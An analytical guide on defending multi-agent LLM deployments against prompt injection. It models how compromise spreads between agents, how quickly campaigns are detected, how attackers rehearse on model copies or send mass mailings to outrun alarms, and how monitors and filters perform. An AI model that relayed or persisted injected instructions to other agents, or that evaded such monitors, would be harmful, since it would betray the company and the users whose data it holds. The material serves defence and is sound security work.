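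Voting among copies of one model is a weak defense because a text that fools one copy is more likely to fool the others. Suppose five reviewers read the same hostile document and each has a 10% chance of approving what the attacker wants. The table compares reviewers who err independently with copies of one model, assuming that one hostile text in five works on the copies and fools half of them on average.

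| Reviewers | Chance that at least one approves | Chance that a majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent reviewers | 41% | 0.9% |
| Five copies of one model | 19% | 10% |

A majority vote among copies of an agent helps only against texts that fool a minority of them. If a text fools half of the copies, a vote among 101 copies approves the attacker's request half of the time, as often as a single copy would. If the text fools 60% of copies, a large group approves the request more often than a single copy would.

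Requiring all five copies to agree would lower the chance of approval to 0.6%, but any one of them could then block a legitimate payment. Keeping the hostile text away from the voters is probably better. In Abedini and colleagues' tests, the honest agents saw only the attacker's arguments and never an outside document. A company can arrange something similar by letting one agent read the invoice and asking the others to judge the proposed payment against the user's request and the order records. But the agent that read the invoice, if compromised, could still persuade the others. In the BAD-ACTS debates, which were between copies of one model, the corrupted agent achieved between 13% and 74% of its goals.

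### Keep the spread below the threshold

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the reproduction number into five factors: how often a compromised agent contacts others, how long it stays active, and the chances that its text arrives, works and persists in the next agent. Because the factors multiply, several modest measures can together achieve a reduction that no single one could. For example, halving any three factors would cut a reproduction number of 1.5 to about 0.19.

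Reducing contacts is the most dependable measure because it works no matter how easily the agents are fooled. If the agent that reads invoices can write only to the agent that prepares payments, and each later agent can also write to only one other, k is 1 and an outbreak cannot grow. At q = 0.5, an outbreak compromises two agents on average. Coordinators and widely read files need the strictest limits and checks. The company should also restrict connections to outside addresses. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on a server that the attacker ran, so this restriction would have stopped it.

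Structured messages extend the separation of planner and reader to every message between agents, which makes hostile text less likely to reach another agent. The invoice reader can return just a supplier number, an amount and a date, which leave no room for an instruction. If the work needs free text, such as a summary of a customer's complaint, the company can send it only to agents that have no tools and cannot write to other agents.

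The company can make each agent's standing instructions read-only to stop an attack from persisting. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, 88% of compromised agents had saved the attack in theirs, and they were about three times as likely to pass it on as the other compromised agents. *EVOMAL* (2026) models spread among coding agents that save material for later use, and it includes a proof that the spread dies out if new material stays in quarantine until it has a valid signature. A classifier can also screen what agents save to memory. The one tested in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught every hostile memory from the main attack but flagged four of 24 harmless ones, and nobody had adapted the attack to avoid it.

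Agents should not inherit trust from one another. If an agent summarises a stranger's email, other agents should trust the summary no more than the email itself, and a delegated task should carry only the permissions the original user gave. Labelling a source as untrusted can help by itself. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, attacks spread much less when agents believed the messages came from a social network.

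A good record is no reason to trust an agent either, since one that has worked well for a year may have read a hostile email this morning. Abedini and colleagues gave agents trust scores based on ten warm-up questions. An attacker that answered those correctly and then turned hostile overturned 95% of correct answers in groups running GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 9% when there were no scores. Rechecking the agents at random afterwards reduced this to 15%, still worse than having no scores.

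Nöther and colleagues added an agent that monitored all messages and ended the session if it detected manipulation. This reduced the corrupted agent's success by 27% to 63%, depending on the model. If a monitor reduced spread by the same proportions, a reproduction number of 1.5 would fall to between 0.56 and 1.1, so the company could not rely on the monitor alone.

The company also cannot look up its reproduction number in a benchmark. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold, so each organisation has to estimate the number for its own deployment. The company could plant test injections that contain a harmless code, as Wang did, and count how many other agents each affected agent passes the code to.

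Such an estimate will be rough, so the company should aim for a kq well below 1. If it estimates kq at 0.5 and the true value is a fifth higher, the expected total per first case rises from 2 to 2.5. The same error on an estimate of 0.9 puts the true value at 1.08, and the outbreak can grow.

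## Detect a campaign before it succeeds

Each additional agent gives attackers another chance to succeed and the company another chance to notice them. A campaign is a series of related attempts by one attacker. If the company can recognise a campaign from one attempt and protect every agent against the rest, a large fleet is safer than the earlier formulas suggest.

### The race between success and detection

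Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, triggers an alarm with probability d and otherwise has no effect. The first success or alarm ends the campaign. The attacker wins on the first attempt with probability p, and on the second with probability (1 − p − d)p, because the first must have had no effect. Adding up the chances for all later attempts gives

p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d)

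If p is 0.1% and d is 5%, the attacker wins about 2% of the time, however many agents the company runs. To lower that to 1%, the company must raise d to about 10%.

A larger fleet also detects the attacker sooner. At a d of 5%, the first alarm comes after about 20 attempts on average. A fleet of 10,000 agents faces that many attempts in about ten hours, a fleet of 1,000 in four days, and a fleet of ten in more than a year.

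However, the 2% applies to each campaign. If 50 persistent attackers try in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. No detection rate could reduce this to 1% while p is 0.1%, because the 50 attackers' first attempts alone carry a risk of about 5%. The company also has to lower p. The table shows the targets for a yearly risk of 1%, assuming that attackers vary their texts enough to make attempts independent.

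| Fleet and campaigns in a year | Target without detection | Target if d is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 instances, 50 campaigns | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 instances, 50 campaigns | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 instances, 500 campaigns | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

When campaigns can be detected, the robustness target depends on the number of campaigns rather than the number of messages in each. Average success and detection rates can still mislead, because the attacks most likely to succeed may also be the hardest to detect. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, the attacker succeeds before any alarm about half the time.

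### The response window

An alarm does not help agents that read a hostile message before the company responds. If agents read w more messages from the campaign between the first alarm and the response, the attacker's chance of success rises to

1 − d/(p + d) × (1 − p)^w

With p at 0.1% and d at 5%, the chance of a breach is 2.9% for ten further messages, 11% for 100 and 64% for 1,000. In the extreme case, an attacker sends 1,000 different messages at once and the agents read them all before anyone can respond, so detection makes no difference and the chance of a breach is 63%. Attackers therefore have good reason to send all their messages at once.

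In the running example, an agent that works around the clock opens a document about every 29 minutes. If an attacker writes to all 1,000 agents at once, they will open about 35 of the messages each minute. If the company responds five minutes after the first alarm, its agents will have opened about 174 more messages, with a 16% chance of a breach. With 10,000 agents, they will have opened about 1,740, and the chance rises to 82%. To keep the risk constant, a company with ten times as many agents has to respond ten times as fast.

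Slowing the mail may be easier. The company could hold the attacker's total chance of success in a single campaign to 1% by raising d to 20% and letting through no more than five further messages. At 35 messages a minute, it would have about nine seconds to respond. If it instead spread mass mailings from unfamiliar senders over a day, it would have about seven minutes. This requires software that can recognise related messages even when the wording differs.

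A quick response also limits the damage from a single text sent to everyone. If the text works on half the copies that read it, about 87 agents fall for it in five minutes, compared with 500 if nobody responds.

### How quickly a fleet can raise the alarm

The best evidence on how quickly targets report a campaign comes from people. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues did not test a mass mailing directly, but they estimate that if 100 employees received the same email, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, employees'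 reports of real phishing led the researchers to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

Software agents can report an attack within seconds, but identical copies vary less than employees do, so if one copy misses an attack, the others probably will too. Suppose each campaign makes up to 1,000 attempts, and the whole fleet misses every attempt in a tenth of campaigns. If each attempt still has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and, in the other campaigns, a 5% chance of being reported, the attacker's average chance of success rises from 2% to about 8%. Most of that 8% comes from the campaigns the fleet misses.

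False alarms are another difficulty. About a third of the employees' reports were wrong, but a second filter handled most of them, leaving staff about 1.5 emails a day to check. The company in the running example would need similar filtering for its roughly 200 false alarms a day.

### Combine alarms from different agents

An attacker can spread attempts so thinly that no single agent's record looks unusual. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of 100 attempts spread over 45 agents. Each agent receives about two attempts, too few to reach an alarm threshold of 3% of its traffic. Someone has to count attempts across the fleet to detect the campaign.

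Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tested whether software can link attempts from the same campaign, using simulated sessions with different agents. Their method compares the sequence of tool calls and the writing style in each session. It scored a pair of sessions from the same campaign higher than a pair from different campaigns 82% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and detectors designed to judge one session at a time reached at most 52%. The method's rate fell to 60% when the different campaigns used the same general type of attack. The researchers did not test attackers who could see the scores and adapt. They recommend using the method to decide what analysts should look at first, and not for automatic blocking.

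Checks on single sessions remain useful. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a model that judged each session separately caught 14 of 26 attacks spread over several sessions, while one that read the full log caught 13. Together they caught 19. The full-log model missed six that the other caught, because signs that are clear in a single session can be hard to notice in a long log.

### Attackers who practise first

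An attacker can avoid most of the risk of detection by practising on another copy of the same model, where the company cannot see the failures. In the Arena, each success against Claude Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts, but at least half of the successful texts then worked again. If an attacker sends the company only a text that works half the time, and d is still 5%, the attacker has a 91% chance of succeeding before being detected.

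Practicing on a copy helps an attacker less if the copy differs from the company's agents, so the company should keep its agents' instructions, tools and filters private.

A model's developer may be able to detect attackers practising on its own service. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which people use many accounts to copy a model by collecting its answers. Monitoring all accounts together caught campaigns with a narrow topic in most weeks, while monitoring each account separately caught none. Combined monitoring still missed campaigns that looked like ordinary use. Developers also can't see attackers practise on a downloaded model.

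### Successes that nobody notices

An attack may also succeed without the company noticing. Dziemian and colleagues included the Arena's concealment requirement because users tend to see only an agent's final reply, and the full record of its actions is too long to check by hand. Of the attempts that triggered the harmful action, 42% also met this requirement for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 24% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro given earlier. Successful attacks on more robust models were not always easier to notice. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, but 38% of the attempts that triggered the harmful action on it met the requirement, compared with 33% for Nova 1 Premier.

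If someone read every reply and recognised every sign of an attack, the company would suffer an average of 1.3 successful attacks on Opus 4.5, or 2.1 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to and including the first one it noticed. That may be tolerable if each attack exposes one mailbox, but not for a weakest-link loss, which one success is enough to cause. In practice, nobody will read 50,000 replies a day. People also often miss their own mistakes, and only 6% of the employees who fell for Lain and colleagues' emails reported them immediately.

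Software may be able to detect attacks that users cannot see. In 39 of the Arena's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a specific harmful action. A company would not know exactly which action to look for, but it can search its records for unusual ones, such as a message with many attachments sent to a new recipient. It can also plant fake passwords that no legitimate task requires. Any attempt to use one is strong evidence that an agent or an account has been compromised.

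### Six thousand emails to one agent

The agent mentioned at the start, which withstood about 6,000 hostile emails, belonged to the developer Fernando Irarrázaval. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. In February 2026, Irarrázaval published its address and challenged people to extract its secret. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval reports that 4,000 emails arrived from 1,600 senders within three days.

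The attempts cost the senders almost nothing, but Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, puts Irarrázaval's bill for running the model at $500, or about eight cents an email. The thousands of incoming emails and the agent's rapid requests triggered Google's fraud detection, but it suspended the agent's account instead of stopping the attackers. Restoring the account took three days. Blocking individual senders would have achieved little, since they sent only 2.5 emails each on average in the first three days. If the same 6,000 emails had been spread evenly across 1,000 inboxes, each would have received six, perhaps too few to trigger any alarm.

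The challenge suggests that low-effort, mostly one-off attacks rarely work on a strong model. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures support an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, which is about 90 times the company's target of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. Even that bound assumes conditions that a real company would not have, because the volume of attacks warned the agent in a way that one hostile email among thousands of ordinary ones would not. After about 500 emails, the agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also began to skip emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

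The attackers had little opportunity to improve, because the agent read its mail every three hours and replied only if an attack worked, according to hackmyclaw (2026), the challenge's website. The prize was at most $1,000, far less than a company's customer database might be worth. The same model did much worse in Anthropic's tests against a practised automated attacker and through a graphical interface.

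### Update defences after the first alarm

One observed attack can be enough to block many similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six types of jailbreak in *Rapid Response*. They took one successful example of each type, had a language model write about 1,000 variations on it and retrained a filter to recognise them. Retraining cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 for kinds of variant the filter had not seen. It made the filter refuse only slightly more harmless requests.

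If the company achieved the 15-fold reduction before its agents read another 1,000 different messages, the chance of a breach from those messages would fall from 63% to about 6%. But Peng and colleagues assumed that someone would recognise a successful attack afterwards, so their method does not protect against a campaign that nobody notices. They also tested variants prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising the attack until it passed the new filter.

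Defences that people update by hand improve more slowly. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attacks from a 2023–24 online game in which players wrote instructions to protect a virtual bank account and tried to break into other players' accounts. Owners returned within a week after only 27% of breaches. When they did return, they had changed their defence within an hour in 32% of cases, within a day in 62% and within a week in 78%.

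After a change, closely related attacks succeeded 22% of the time, down from 52%. The exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time, down from 86%. A company should therefore rerun an attack in several variations before it considers the weakness fixed.

The game's records also helped attackers, because players could read and copy every text that others had used against them. Copied texts accounted for 23% of the successful break-ins that Chen and colleagues analysed. The company should limit who can read the full text of attacks in its logs, and should keep that text away from its other agents.

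Developers can also look for new attacks themselves. OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated testing found a new class of prompt injection. ITPro reports that OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work best. This can fix a weakness before an outsider finds it, but retraining takes too long to stop a mass mailing already under way.

### What to measure

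A company that relies on detection should track four figures. The values in the table limit one attacker's chance of success to 1% when p is 0.1%.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate per attempt | Plant harmless test injections among real documents and count how many trigger an alarm | 20% |
| Messages delivered before the response | Send a test mailing to the whole fleet and count how many agents open it after the first alarm | At most 5 |
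| Time to respond | Measure the time from the first alarm until no agent can open a related message | 9 seconds, or 7 minutes if mass mailings are spread over a day |
| Time to revoke access across the fleet | Cancel all the agents' credentials in a drill and note when the last one stops working | Less than an attacker needs to copy the data |

The detection rate is much easier to measure than a very low attack success rate. If 80 of 400 independent test injections trigger an alarm, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%. The tests should include attacks that have beaten the model, since a detector that catches only crude attempts will do little to stop a capable attacker. The company should also run some tests at night and at weekends, when staff may take longer to respond.

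Revoking access quickly matters most after an attack has succeeded, because it limits how many other agents the compromised one can reach. Credentials that expire after an hour limit that reach even when nobody notices the attack, as long as the compromised agent cannot renew them.
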